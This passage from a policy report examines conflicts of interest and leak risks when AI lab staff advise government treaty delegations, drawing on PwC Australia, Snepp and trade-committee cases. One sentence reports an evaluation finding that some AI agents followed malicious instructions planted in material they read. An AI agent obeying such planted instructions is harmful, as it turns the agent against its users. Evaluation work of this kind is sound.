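The limit of 130 days a year caused a separate dispute. In September 2025, Warren and seven other members of Congress wrote to Sacks to ask how many days he had worked (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). By then the administration was in its 167th business day. Under ethics office guidance, a day counts if the employee is paid for it or does more than trivial work. Craft Ventures had said that Sacks split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted only days when he did the job. Neither gave a total. Sacks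 resigned from the post in March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*.

A special government employee could serve on a delegation that met for a few weeks a year and stay within the 130-day limit. An incident channel would be harder to staff this way if the engineer had to answer messages on most evenings. A special government employee could also attend a closed session one day and a product meeting at the lab the next.

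### The exchange programme's limit on knowledge

The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, can borrow company employees under section 1599g of title 10 of the US Code. The statute, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§1599g Public-private Talent Exchange*, requires a written agreement between the department, the company and the employee. An assignment lasts from three months to two years and can be extended to a total of four years.

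An employee on exchange may not have access to trade secrets or other nonpublic information "of commercial value to the private-sector organization" that sent them. This covers any nonpublic information that would be useful to the home company, whoever owns it. The employee therefore could not see a rival's safety tests or, very probably, a draft training limit, because a lab that knew the limit in advance could change its plans before its competitors did.

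Employees can't forget a secret once they learn it. This arrangement comes closer to solving that problem than any nondisclosure agreement, because they never learn the secret. But it also prevents them from helping with much of what a delegation discusses in private. An exchange engineer could explain how training software handles an interrupted run, for example, but couldn't be told why the question mattered.

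The law also forbids exchange participants from doing work that is "inherently governmental in nature". Federal contracting rules count conducting foreign relations as such work, so an engineer on exchange could not negotiate. Until 2021 the Secretary of Defense could grant written exceptions. The intelligence agencies' version of the programme still allows exceptions, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the statute, but it has a similar bar on commercially valuable information.

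Two other terms suit treaty work badly. The company can end an assignment at any time and for any reason, so a lab that disliked the way talks were going could withdraw its engineer. Returning employees also face fewer restrictions since Congress removed section 207 from the laws covering the programme in the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year. Before the change, according to the Department of War's *PPTE Fact Sheet* (2026), a returning engineer could not contact the old office on the company's behalf for one or two years. The engineer can now do so at once and "brings back invaluable insights and relationships", which the department counts as a benefit to both the company and itself. Sharing those insights may be good for weapons development, but on a treaty delegation the government would be trying to keep them from the lab.

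### Officers who keep their company jobs

In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI and by then an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab. Their role was to advise on targeted projects, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025).

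A reserve officer takes an oath and answers to a military chain of command, which partly addresses the concern about divided loyalty. But reserve pay is far lower than what a company offers. Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) put the likely pay at about $10,000 a year and noted that Sankar had sold $367.9 million in Palantir stock in the previous year. It also reported that the executives would not withdraw from their companies' dealings with the Defense Department. An Army spokesman said the executives would not make purchasing decisions. MeriTalk reported that on 1 July the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the department's inspector general to investigate possible conflicts of interest.

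The Army described stricter rules when it commissioned three more executives in June 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), a spokesman said that members of the unit had to stay out of any matter affecting their financial interests, file a confidential financial disclosure and take ethics training every year. Lawyers review each task, and members may not help choose suppliers. The Navy plans a similar scheme, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026).

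Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said in January 2026 that these rules barred Sankar from working on any AI programme as a reservist, but that he had been very helpful on managing the Army's talent. A lab executive under the same rules would probably have to leave the room when the delegation discussed limits on training. If officials waived the rules, the executive could stay, but would still have the interests that the rules were meant to control. Special government employees and people on exchange face the same choice between recusal and a waiver, because section 208 applies to them too.

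### Stale knowledge and lower pay

People who want company engineers on delegations can fairly reply that outsiders fall behind. A specialist who left a lab two years ago may not know how it now schedules training runs or how long it keeps the logs. Sacks gave this reason for staying half in Silicon Valley, saying it meant "staying on the cutting edge". The nuclear precedents are less reassuring than they look, because the physics of a centrifuge or an underground explosion changes slowly. The national laboratories had also designed bombs themselves, whereas no government laboratory in the United States has trained a leading AI model.

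Pay makes it hard to hire replacements. Most salaries on the standard federal scale are capped just below $200,000 a year, although some agencies can pay specialists more. A leading lab may pay an experienced researcher several times that, much of it in shares. A researcher who becomes a regular federal employee may have to sell those shares or give up unvested options, while a colleague who advises the government while still employed by the lab keeps both.

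Britain has shown that a government can still recruit such people. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 under a different name, reported more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and a budget of about £66 million a year. It advertised some technical jobs with salaries of up to about £145,000. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The staff test models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and try to defeat the companies' safeguards.

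The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards institute NIST and appears to be much smaller. Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor in the 2024 fiscal year. Despite its modest capacity, CAISI has evaluated foreign models as well as American ones. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on 19 benchmarks. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in material they encountered.

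CAISI could do this work because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models. Such testing would help a delegation judge what a finished model can do, but not whether a training run lasted two weeks or six, or whether somebody had deleted the logs early. To answer those questions, testers would need regular practice with real training records before a dispute began.

Section 1599g offers one way to give officials technical knowledge, because it also lets the Defense Department send its own employees to a company. The department can keep paying them and require them to serve the government afterwards for twice the length of the assignment. An official who spent a year with a lab's infrastructure team would owe two years of service, long enough to advise a delegation while the knowledge was still fresh. The lab would have to agree to the assignment, and it could offer the official a job once the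 two years were up.

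## Do clearances and signed promises stop leaks to an employer?

The government relies on a signed promise whenever a company engineer hears government secrets. For classified information in the United States, this promise is Standard Form 312, a two-page contract between the signer and the government.

The signer agrees never to give classified information, written or spoken, to anyone the government has not authorised to receive it. A signer who is unsure whether a fact is classified must check with an official before repeating it. The duty lasts for life unless the government releases the signer in writing. A signer who breaks it can lose the clearance and the job, and may face prosecution under laws such as the Espionage Act. The government can also ask a court to forbid an unauthorised disclosure, and the signer assigns to the government any royalties or other payments that come from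 one.

Standard Form 312 does not require signers to submit their writing for official review before publication. People who see intelligence from especially sensitive sources accept that duty by signing a separate agreement, Form 4414, and the CIA imposes it on its own staff. An engineer who had studied satellite pictures of a Chinese data centre would probably have signed both forms.

### Taking the profits

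The leading case on these agreements is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980). When Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968, he promised not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. He later published a book about its work in South Vietnam without first showing it to the agency. For the purposes of the lawsuit, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information.

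The Court still ruled against Snepp, holding that he had broken his trust by denying the CIA the chance to check the manuscript, whatever was in it. It imposed a constructive trust on his profits, which meant that he had to hand them over to the government. He had already received about $60,000 in advances.

The Court chose this remedy because the harm that such a book does is impossible to quantify, and a trial over punitive damages might force the CIA to reveal in court the secrets it wanted to protect. Three justices dissented. They found no basis for the remedy in statute, contract or common law, and argued that a book without secrets had not harmed the interest that the agreement protected.

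After Snepp, the government can enforce a promise of prepublication review without proving that a secret got out. This is much less useful against a leak to an employer. A book has a publication date and royalties, but an engineer who comes home from Geneva and advises a manager against a project leaves no manuscript for officials to review. The lab gains by avoiding a mistake, and it never signed Standard Form 312. The form also does not expressly forbid a signer to privately use classified information without telling anybody.

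### Valuable information that is not classified

Much of what a lab would like to know may not be classified, in which case Standard Form 312 would not cover it. For example, a draft limit on training runs might be only trade-sensitive, and a rival's test results might be confidential business information.

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets and other confidential business data that they received through their work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. Offenders lose their jobs and can be fined, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The Act covers special government employees because they are employees, but it generally doesn't cover representative members. It protects information about companies, so it would not normally apply to the government's own plan for a training limit.

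Prosecutors have had trouble filling that gap with other laws. In United States v. Blaszczak, a jury convicted a federal health official, a consultant and two hedge fund partners over leaked plans to cut payments for medical treatment. In December 2022 a federal appeals court in New York threw out the fraud and theft convictions. It held that an agency's confidential plans for a regulation were not "property" or a "thing of value" under the laws in the case.

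The executive branch's ethics rules address this problem more directly. They forbid employees, including special government employees, to let anyone improperly use nonpublic information for private gain, including through advice or recommendations. An engineer serving as a special government employee would therefore break the rules by steering the lab away from a project because of what happened in a closed session. The usual consequence is discipline, which may not worry someone who has already returned to the lab. For a representative member, the government needs a separate agreement, which should prohibit using the information as well as disclosing it.

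### PwC Australia

The closest known case of a private adviser passing confidential government plans to an employer comes from Australia. In the early 2010s, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, was drafting international rules to stop multinational companies from shifting profits to low-tax countries. The Australian Treasury consulted experts on turning those rules into national law, including Peter Collins, who led international tax services at the accounting and consulting firm PwC Australia.

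*PwC* (2023), by the Australian Senate Finance and Public Administration References Committee, gives the fullest account. Collins signed a confidentiality agreement with the Treasury on 11 December 2013 and joined its tax advisory group. He signed further agreements in April 2016 and February 2018. The Treasury briefed him in confidence on a planned law against artificial tax structures, a tax on diverted profits, and rules for arrangements that exploit differences between countries' tax systems. He also took part in confidential consultations run by the Board of Taxation, which advises the government.

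Collins passed confidential information to PwC partners and staff in Australia and abroad, and some of them passed it on to clients or potential clients. By the time the law against artificial structures took effect on 1 January 2016, PwC had prepared to sell companies ways around it. One part of this effort, Project North America, brought in at least A$2.5 million from its first round of work. The schemes put A$180 million a year in tax at risk.

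Collins appeared before a Senate inquiry into corporate tax avoidance in April 2015, while the breaches were under way. Tom Seymour, who then ran PwC's tax and legal business and later became chief executive, appeared with him. Seymour told the senators that he trusted his staff's ethics completely and would be shocked to learn of any lawbreaking at the firm.

#### How the breach came out

The Australian Taxation Office found the leak while investigating attempts by companies to avoid the new law. It had noticed these attempts by April 2016, and later that year it demanded documents from the four largest accounting firms. PwC responded with thousands of claims of legal privilege, but at the end of 2017 officials found hints in the material they did receive that Collins had broken his promise. In a 2022 case, a federal judge ruled that PwC had wrongly claimed privilege over more than half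 of about 15,500 documents the tax office had requested.

The tax office told the Treasury that it had general concerns, but taxpayer confidentiality law prevented it from explaining them. Collins signed his third agreement with the Treasury in February 2018, after the tax office had found the first hints.

The tax office gave selected documents to the federal police in March 2018. About a year later, the two agencies decided that the evidence did not support a formal investigation. Kershaw, the police commissioner, said in *Opening Statement Budget Estimates* that the police received no formal report of a crime until the Treasury made one on 24 May 2023.

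Meanwhile, in July 2020, the tax office had referred Collins to the Tax Practitioners Board, which registers and disciplines tax agents. The Board opened its investigation in January 2021 and announced the result two years later. This was just over nine years after Collins's first promise and about five years after the tax office's first clue.

The public did not learn how widely the information had spread until May 2023, when a Senate committee published 144 pages of redacted PwC emails. The firm later gave senators the names of 63 current or former partners and staff who had received at least one email containing confidential information about the new law. PwC said the email had gone to two large distribution lists and that readers could not tell from it that a confidence had been broken. It identified only four people as involved in the breach. The senators accepted that some recipients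 might be innocent, but concluded that PwC had covered up the breach for years.

PwC's point about the email is plausible and worrying. Once an adviser puts a government plan into an ordinary work message, colleagues may not be able to tell it from the adviser's own expertise. They can then use it without knowing they are helping to break a promise.

#### The penalties

The Tax Practitioners Board (2023) cancelled Collins's registration and banned him from registering again for two years. It gave PwC penalties that were mild for a large firm, ordering it to improve its training and its handling of conflicts of interest and to report on its progress twice a year.

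The release of the emails had heavier consequences. Seymour stepped down as chief executive within a week, and PwC put nine partners on leave. The government stopped giving the firm work, and PwC had to sell its government consulting arm, according to The Nightly's *Former PwC boss suspended, fined by accountants’ peak body*. The accountants' body also stripped Seymour of his fellowship.

In September 2025 the Tax Practitioners Board (2025) also cancelled Seymour's registration and banned him for four years, twice as long as Collins. The Board found that Seymour had received notice that Collins and others who reported to him would take part in confidential Treasury consultations. Seymour disputes the Board's findings. *De Cure and TPB wrap up work on PwC tax* (Ravlic, 2025) reports that by October the Board had finished the nine cases it took up after the original two.

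In 2024, Parliament changed the law to let tax officials tell the Treasury when they suspect that an adviser has broken a confidence. It also raised the maximum penalty for promoting tax-avoidance schemes from A$7.8 million to more than A$780 million.

PwC can again compete for government work. The Australian Department of Finance's *Examination of PwC Australia's Ethical Soundness* (2025) looked at the firm's response to an independent review that made 23 recommendations on its governance and culture. In a briefing from about the start of 2026, the department said it was treating PwC like any other supplier, and that the firm was giving it updates every six months. It said it would reconsider if the police found significant new information.

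The police investigation was still open at that point. Officers had searched two homes and PwC premises, and by October 2025 they had reviewed 90,000 documents. The Australian Federal Police said the case was complex because of the age of the events, legal privilege and an immunity connected with other investigations.

#### How much the case proves

Collins is one of an unknown number of advisers, and many others may have kept their promises. He had signed confidentiality agreements with the Treasury, which are different from a security clearance. But a clearance investigation might well have found nothing wrong with a senior partner whose firm made money from the knowledge he brought back.

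The remedy from Snepp, forfeiture of the gains, is also weak when the harm far exceeds those gains. PwC would have forfeited the A$2.5 million it earned from the first round, while the tax at risk each year was 72 times as much. A lab that learned of a training limit early could likewise gain a modest advantage and do far more damage to an agreement.

### An agency that reports its breaches

The US International Trade Commission publishes unusually detailed accounts of broken confidentiality promises. It investigates whether imports harm American industries and hears complaints that imports infringe patents. Companies in these cases hand over private data such as prices. The Commission lets certain outside lawyers and consultants for the other side see the data under an administrative protective order. It has published summaries of breaches of these orders since 1991.

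These summaries cover few cases. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *APO Violations in AD/CV, IPR Cases Can Yield Sanctions* reports ten for the 2022 fiscal year, five about intellectual property and five about unfairly priced or subsidised imports. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Summary of Commission Practice Relating to Administrative Protective Orders* (2024) describes four for 2024, and the Commission found a breach in each.

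| What happened in the 2024 cases | Who noticed | Commission's response |
|---|---|---|
| Two law firms filed a joint public brief with confidential data in a footnote; software could still recover the data from the corrected version | One of the two firms | One reprimand, one warning |
| A law firm filed and sent out a brief with two unredacted tables | Another law firm, about two hours later | Two reprimands, one warning |
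| A law firm filed another party's confidential data and sent it to its own clients | Opposing lawyers, the next day | Two reprimands |
| An economic consultant showed confidential price data on a slide at two meetings and a public hearing | A Commission employee | One reprimand |

The Commission judged all these breaches inadvertent, and all the reprimands were private. It treats an honest mistake, quick action and a clean recent record as reasons for leniency. The usual causes are routine errors, such as a missed redaction or a document sent to the wrong people. People also sometimes fail to return or destroy confidential material when a case ends.

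We can't work out from these figures how often people break their promises, because the 2024 summary does not give the number of protective orders in force or the number of people with access. The fall from ten cases to four may reflect only when the Commission finished its investigations.

The four cases are also of the kind that is easiest to detect, since in each one somebody spotted confidential data in a document. None involved a consultant who remembered a competitor's prices and later used them to advise a client on a bid. The lawyers and consultants may never do this, but the Commission would have great difficulty finding out if they did.

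The protective orders used in import-injury cases do have one advantage over Standard Form 312. People who receive confidential data must promise to use it "solely for the purposes of" the investigation or a review of its result, and must promptly report any possible breach. After the case, each person must certify that, as far as they know, all copies have been returned or destroyed, and a single certificate for the whole firm is not enough. A treaty delegation could copy all of these terms.

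### American trade advisers

Evidence about advisers on American trade committees would be more relevant, but the rules for those advisers set out their duties without showing how often anyone breaks them. Schnare requires cleared Commerce Department advisers to report on their foreign travel and finances. Those reports might expose an adviser paid by a foreign government, but not one who had passed confidential information to a manager at their own company.

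Leaks from trade talks are also hard to trace. In November 2013, WikiLeaks published a draft chapter on intellectual property from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that the United States was negotiating with 11 other countries. WikiLeaks did not name its source, who could have been an official or an adviser from any of the 12. That leak was a whole document, published for anyone to read, whereas an adviser might leak information to an employer in one remark over lunch. So even if the US government had never caught a trade adviser leaking, that would be weak evidence that advisers keep quiet at work.

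### Using a secret without repeating it

A company can benefit from confidential information without the information leaving the company. In June 2026, KPMG Australia confirmed that its staff had shared sensitive information about Optus, a telecommunications company, with a KPMG team bidding to audit Optus's rival Telstra (Claims Journal, *PMG Australia Scandal Widens After It Confirms Optus Data Was Also Misused*, 2026). The information belonged to a company rather than a government, but negotiators would fear similar misuse by a lab.

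Outsiders had little chance of seeing it. The wider scandal over client data at KPMG began with a whistleblower's allegations, and the corporate regulator opened a formal investigation into three partners, as Tuoi Tre News reported in *KPMG Australia faces probe by corporate regulator* (2026).

Confidential information might influence a lab's work even if the engineer who heard it never tells a colleague. Suppose the engineer hears in a closed session that both governments would accept a low limit on the size of training runs. Back at the lab, the engineer argues for research on smaller models, giving sound technical reasons that any colleague might have given. The engineer may not know how much the session influenced the advice, and an investigator would find no forbidden message.

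#### Debriefings and later assignments

A debriefing after each session reminds the engineer of the duty of secrecy. This may prevent careless mistakes like those in the Trade Commission's cases, but Collins signed three agreements and had plenty of reminders. A debriefing would be more useful if officials used it to list what the engineer had learned that the lab would want to know. They could then decide which kinds of work the engineer should avoid, and for how long.

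The lab might agree, for example, that an engineer who had heard a draft training limit would not help plan training runs until the governments published or dropped the limit. In the meantime, the engineer could test finished models. Of the available safeguards, this one deals most directly with knowledge that a person cannot forget. But the lab would lose the engineer's help with planning, so it might send somebody it could easily spare, who would be less useful to the delegation.

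The company also has to enforce the restriction. Rohit Bansal, a former bank examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, joined Goldman Sachs in 2014. He was temporarily banned from working for a bank he had supervised, but Goldman assigned him to work for it. He also obtained confidential documents from a former colleague at the Federal Reserve. Goldman paid New York State's financial regulator $50 million in 2015 and the Federal Reserve $36.3 million in 2016. Bansal and the colleague pleaded guilty to misdemeanours.

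#### Logs and company records

Access logs like the ones USTR keeps for its trade advisers may deter an engineer from reading documents the task doesn't require, but they do not record what the engineer tells colleagues at the company.

In the PwC case, the important evidence was in the firm's own emails, and the firm resisted handing over documents. A government could therefore require a lab to keep relevant messages and turn them over if officials suspect a breach. The lab would reasonably want a neutral reviewer to read the messages first, because they would also contain its trade secrets.

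The lab could also deposit a sealed copy of its current training plans with a neutral party before the engineer joins the delegation. If the lab later dropped a large project, investigators could check whether it had already planned to do so. This would help an innocent engineer as much as the government. But AI companies change their plans often, and a comparison would show that the plans had changed but not why.

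#### Making the company answerable

The Treasury's agreements were with Collins personally. The Tax Practitioners Board could act against PwC as well because the firm was a registered tax agent and had failed to manage its conflicts of interest. AI labs have no similar registration to lose, so a lab must sign its own agreement to be held responsible for what its engineer does with secrets.

The agreement could include penalties like those in the Trade Commission's rules. A person who commits a breach in an import-injury case can be banned from practicing before the Commission for up to seven years, and the ban can extend to the person's partners and employer. Exclusion from future delegations might hurt a lab more than a fine, especially if its rivals kept their seats. A fine would have to reflect the damage to the negotiations as well as the lab's gain.

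Penalties on companies give managers a reason to hide a breach. PwC did not report Collins to the Tax Practitioners Board, although it had a legal duty to do so. Lighter penalties for companies that promptly report themselves would help, as they do at the Trade Commission. So would protection for staff who report a breach to the government. A junior researcher who found a negotiator's fallback position in a lab's planning document would need to know whom to call and that they would not lose their job for calling.

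## Does company advice tilt a government's position?

An adviser who keeps every secret can still give slanted advice, which is harder to detect than a leak. The PwC partners left evidence of their leak in emails, but slanted advice looks just like honest advice. An engineer who tells negotiators that inspecting a data centre would take six weeks might be right, mistaken or protecting the lab.

American trade advisers serve as representative members and are openly partisan, but USTR argued in court that their advice deserved the same protection as advice from neutral consultants. The dispute began in March 2012, when the news organisation Intellectual Property Watch and its editor, William New, asked USTR for records on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, including its messages to and from four industry committees. USTR released 354 pages and withheld the rest, so New and his organisation sued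 in a federal court in New York.

In Intellectual Property Watch v. USTR, the government relied partly on an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act for memoranda within or between agencies. The trade advisory committees are not agencies, but courts sometimes extend the exemption to outside consultants who work much like an agency's own staff. In September 2015 Judge Edgardo Ramos refused to extend it to the committees. The Supreme Court had described the typical consultant as having no interest of its own and owing obligations only "to truth and its sense of what good judgment calls for". USTR conceded that the committees were not disinterested but argued that the law did not require them to be. The federal appeals court for New York had never expressly held that, and Ramos declined to do so.

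USTR's defeat was limited. Ramos let it withhold draft treaty chapters and two internal strategy memoranda as classified. He also held that section 135 of the Trade Act lets USTR withhold advice that companies submit in confidence, but he required USTR to justify its redactions in more detail. According to Intellectual Property Watch's *Industry's Proposed Changes To Draft TPP Not Protected Under National Security Exemption* (2016), he later ruled that the national security exemption did not cover treaty text suggested by industry. In *Intellectual Property Watch et al v. United States Trade Representative* (2018), Ramos decided in USTR's favour on the remaining messages. The government can therefore treat its advisers as partisans and still withhold their advice from people who might correct it.

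The released emails show companies trying to shape the treaty. New (2015), in *Confidential USTR Emails Show Close Industry Involvement In TPP Negotiations*, wrote that corporate representatives had "a special seat at the negotiating table", though New was also a plaintiff. According to USTR, companies used some emails to compare the draft with earlier trade agreements and argue for particular wording, and others to explain, with company data, why they supported or opposed a proposal. Proving that an email changed the American position would require knowing what USTR intended to do before the email arrived.

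### Who sits on the trade committees

The fullest official audit of the committees is GAO's *Advisory Committee System Should Be Updated to Better Serve U.S. Policy Needs* (2002). GAO surveyed 720 of the 735 advisers, received 515 replies and conducted 168 interviews. Of the 27 USTR negotiators interviewed, 18 said they had received useful advice from the system. In one case, eight to ten committee members, mostly lawyers, went through a draft trade agreement with Chile line by line and gave USTR numerous changes, which the American side presented to the Chileans. The changes may have corrected bad drafting, favoured the members' employers, or both.

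But advisers often felt ignored. In the survey, 41 percent said that when agencies departed from a committee's advice, officials told the committee less than half the time. Thirty percent thought the government scheduled consultations at times when advice could have little or no effect on negotiations.

Seats were also out of proportion to each sector's share of the economy. Agriculture had 222 of the system's 745 members in the 2001 fiscal year but accounted for less than 1.5 percent of US output. Services had fewer than 50 members but accounted for more than half of output. Officials told GAO that membership mostly reflected which companies wanted to join, and that agencies had seldom determined who should be members.

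The intellectual property committee had no representative of generic drug makers, whose business depends on other companies' patents expiring. Brand-name drug companies can compete with each other and still agree that patents should last longer, so adding more of them would not have brought in the argument against longer patents.

More than 60 percent of the advisers who replied opposed adding non-business members to their own committees. One committee chair feared that business members would speak less freely if outsiders might reveal what they said. But lawsuits had already forced the lumber and paper committees to accept environmental representatives, and both committees were reportedly working productively.

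Business still dominated two decades later. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Business Interests Dominate U.S. Trade Advisory System, Gain Access to Trade-Pact Texts* (2023) counted 479 advisers, of whom 401, or 84 percent, represented business. Of the 16 from the technology sector, 14 represented corporate interests. The group campaigns against corporate power, but it based its count on a named list of advisers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Voice of Business* replies that the industry committees must balance firms of different sizes and perspectives, and that they include both small and large companies. Both can be right, since a committee can balance large and small firms and still include nobody who would be harmed by the policies those firms want.

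### What a seat is worth

No study seems to have isolated the effect of a committee seat on a tariff or a treaty clause. The closest work measures how hard companies lobby. *Firms Lobbying for Preferential Trade*, a working paper by Park and Stone, follows 1,352 companies that appeared on Fortune's list of the world's 500 largest between 1992 and 2018. Executives from 39 of them sat on the senior trade committee during that period. The paper covers 24 trade agreements that the United States proposed.

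Park and Stone compared how lobbying changed at companies with a seat and at similar companies without one after talks on an agreement began. They matched companies whose seats and negotiations had followed the same pattern over the previous four years, and gave more weight to comparison companies with similar Fortune rankings and records of American acquisitions. In the year after talks began, the number of reports of lobbying USTR rose by 0.79 more at companies with a seat than at the others, a large difference given that the average company filed only 0.23 such reports. Lobbying of Congress did not rise in the same way.

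Companies with a seat therefore seem to lobby USTR more while the terms are still being negotiated, but the paper does not measure whether they got what they wanted. The seat also may not be the cause of the extra lobbying. The method removes fixed differences between companies, but a company might seek a seat because it expects talks that matter to it, and would have lobbied anyway. Lobbying by American drug companies suggests this is a real possibility. Few had a seat, yet their lobbying of USTR rose by 1.49 reports more than other American companies' in the year talks began, and by 1.96 more the year after.

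Companies' political spending is associated with better results in at least one American programme. In one sample of company requests for exemptions from the Trump administration's tariffs on Chinese goods, officials approved 1,022 and rejected 5,993. The successful companies had made larger campaign contributions and spent more on lobbying. This comparison alone doesn't show that the money caused the approvals, and it covers spending rather than committee seats.

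Access can also push policy in different directions. In *Firms, Trade Policy, and Special Interest Institutions*, Cha and Osgood combined tariff and trade data covering 19 million product-country-years. Stronger access for interest groups was associated with higher tariffs in industries that struggled against imports and exported little, but with lower tariffs where large firms in such industries also exported or made goods abroad. Cha and Osgood measured access mainly by countries' rules on corporate campaign contributions, so their results aren't direct evidence about committees. But the results suggest that officials need to know what the dominant companies want before they can guess which policy their advice will favor.

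### A postal operator in charge of the delegation

Until 1998 the US Postal Service led American delegations to the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that sets rules for international mail, while competing with private couriers such as FedEx and UPS. According to GAO's *Postal and Telecommunications Sector Representation in International Organizations* (1998), Postal Service staff made up most of the delegation to the union's 1994 congress. The couriers' trade association asked the president for a place on that delegation and did not get one. The Postal Service prepared American policy mainly through informal briefings, with little public notice.

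The couriers alleged that the Postal Service gained an unfair advantage from negotiating the rules and from its exclusive access to foreign postal services. The Postal Service replied that Congress had given it the job, and that the union's agreements placed no obligations on private couriers. GAO's task was to compare the postal and telecommunications systems. It established who ran the delegation and how, but did not decide whether the Postal Service had abused its position.

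Congress acted without waiting for proof that the Postal Service had tilted the US position. In October 1998 it gave the State Department primary responsibility for international postal policy, though the Postal Service could still advise. A 2006 law forbids State to conclude an agreement that gives the Postal Service, a private courier or anyone else an undue preference in competitive services. A similar rule would be useful for AI talks because it would apply to the agreement itself, so nobody would have to prove an adviser's motives. Congress could forbid terms that favour one lab without a safety reason.

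The policy dispute continued after the head of the delegation changed. American businesses kept complaining that the union's rates made it cheaper to send a small parcel from China than across the United States. The union agreed to let countries set more of their own rates only in September 2019, after the Trump administration threatened to leave.

### Shipping companies and seabed miners

Company staff regularly join national delegations at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, which has no guideline against the practice comparable to the tobacco treaty's. InfluenceMap, a research group that tracks corporate lobbying, found that 31 percent of countries at a 2017 meeting of the IMO's environment committee had direct business interests in their delegations. In 2021 the New York Times reported that about one delegate in four came from industry. These figures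 do not show a decline, because the first is a share of countries and the second is a share of delegates.

They also show only who attended. Countries with large merchant fleets might have resisted limits on ships' emissions without any company staff in the room. International Registries, a private company based in Virginia, runs the Marshall Islands' ship registry, and its staff have long served on the country's delegation. Yet in 2015 the foreign minister, Tony de Brum, went to the agency himself to call for a target on shipping emissions, and in 2021 the country joined the Solomon Islands in proposing a levy of $100 a tonne on those emissions. A government that knows what it wants can overrule its industry delegates, but this is much harder if it relies on them to explain the subject.

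The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters and requires companies to have a state sponsor. The Pacific island state of Nauru sponsors a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. In February 2019 the firm's chief executive, Gerard Barron, addressed the Authority's council from Nauru's seat. In June 2021 Nauru invoked a treaty provision that gave the Authority two years to finish its mining rules, which the firm was waiting for. Critics allege that the firm was steering its sponsor, but Nauru had its own reasons to hurry, including the money it stood to earn from mining.

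The allegation about data is more serious. When a developed country or a company it sponsors applies for a site, it normally has to survey enough seabed for two mines of similar value. The Authority reserves half for developing countries or its own mining enterprise. In August 2022 the New York Times, citing internal documents and interviews, reported that the Authority had begun giving mining executives data on valuable reserved areas in 2007 and had then set some of the sites aside for the company's future use. The Authority and the company denied any impropriety, and no court seems to have ruled on it.

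Most countries have no leading AI lab. In an AI agreement with many members, a small state might depend on one foreign company's engineers as heavily as Nauru depends on its mining partner. The other governments would at least need to know who paid those engineers.

### Would rival labs correct each other?

Defenders of company advice can reply that a known bias is safer than officials' ignorance. Negotiators who consult nobody may agree to an inspection that can't work. If a company on an advisory panel makes a false claim, its competitors on the panel have good reason to expose it. CIGI's *A Sovereign Advisory System for Canada* argues that Canada weakened itself by letting its formal trade committees lapse, and that occasional round tables do not give Canadian negotiators the confidential technical advice their counterparts receive.

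Officials may find it hard to correct for a company's bias even when they know its size. Suppose they know that a lab wants a training limit 20 percent higher than safety would justify. If they routinely lower its recommendation to compensate, the lab can recommend a higher figure. Officials may end up trusting only vague statements, such as that the limit should be high or low. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

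Vijay Krishna and John Morgan added a second expert in *A Model of Expertise* (2001). In their model, consulting both always helps if their biases run in opposite directions, and never helps if they run in the same direction. The model assumes that both experts know all the facts. In practice, a second lab could catch the first one's honest mistakes, even if both wanted the same outcome.

The leading labs would sometimes disagree. A lab that had already completed a very large training run might welcome a limit that stopped a rival from catching up, and the rival would look hard for flaws in the first lab's argument. But no lab is likely to want foreign inspectors in its data centres, so officials would have little more reason to believe an inspection was impractical if four labs said so than if one did. The leading labs might also all benefit from a testing requirement that a company with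 50 employees could not afford.

Smaller labs voiced a similar worry in August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the administration did not plan to publish the voluntary testing framework that leading companies had accepted at the White House that week. An unnamed source said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it. The framework reportedly covers only closed models, which outsiders cannot download. Smaller and open-source labs feared that customers would prefer these "government-approved" models.

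The effect on competition could go either way. Nolan noted that leaving out open models could also help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer regulatory hurdles. The smaller labs have their own commercial interests. The reporting does not show that a large lab asked for any rule to hurt them, but it does show that some companies could comment on rules their competitors could not read. On a treaty delegation, secrecy would make the same imbalance much harder for outsiders to notice.

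A delegation could include at least one adviser who would be worse off if the leading labs got the terms they wanted. This might be someone from a smaller lab, or a government tester whose job would be harder without inspections. The smaller lab's adviser would also be biased, but probably in a different way about testing costs.

Officials could also check the claim that an inspection would take six weeks. They could ask each lab for a written breakdown of the work before the labs learned each other's answers, then time the longest step in a practice inspection. Each adviser could declare what their employer would gain or lose from a shorter visit. If officials wrote down their own position before asking for advice, an auditor could later see which advice had changed it.

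## Can rival companies' secrets be kept apart?

An AI agreement might require labs to declare how much computing power they use. Suppose three American labs, A, B and C, do so in confidence, and officials show an advisory panel only the total, 100 units. An engineer from lab A who sits on the panel knows that A used 40, so he can work out that B and C used 60 together. If C has published its own figure of 15, he can also work out that B used 45.

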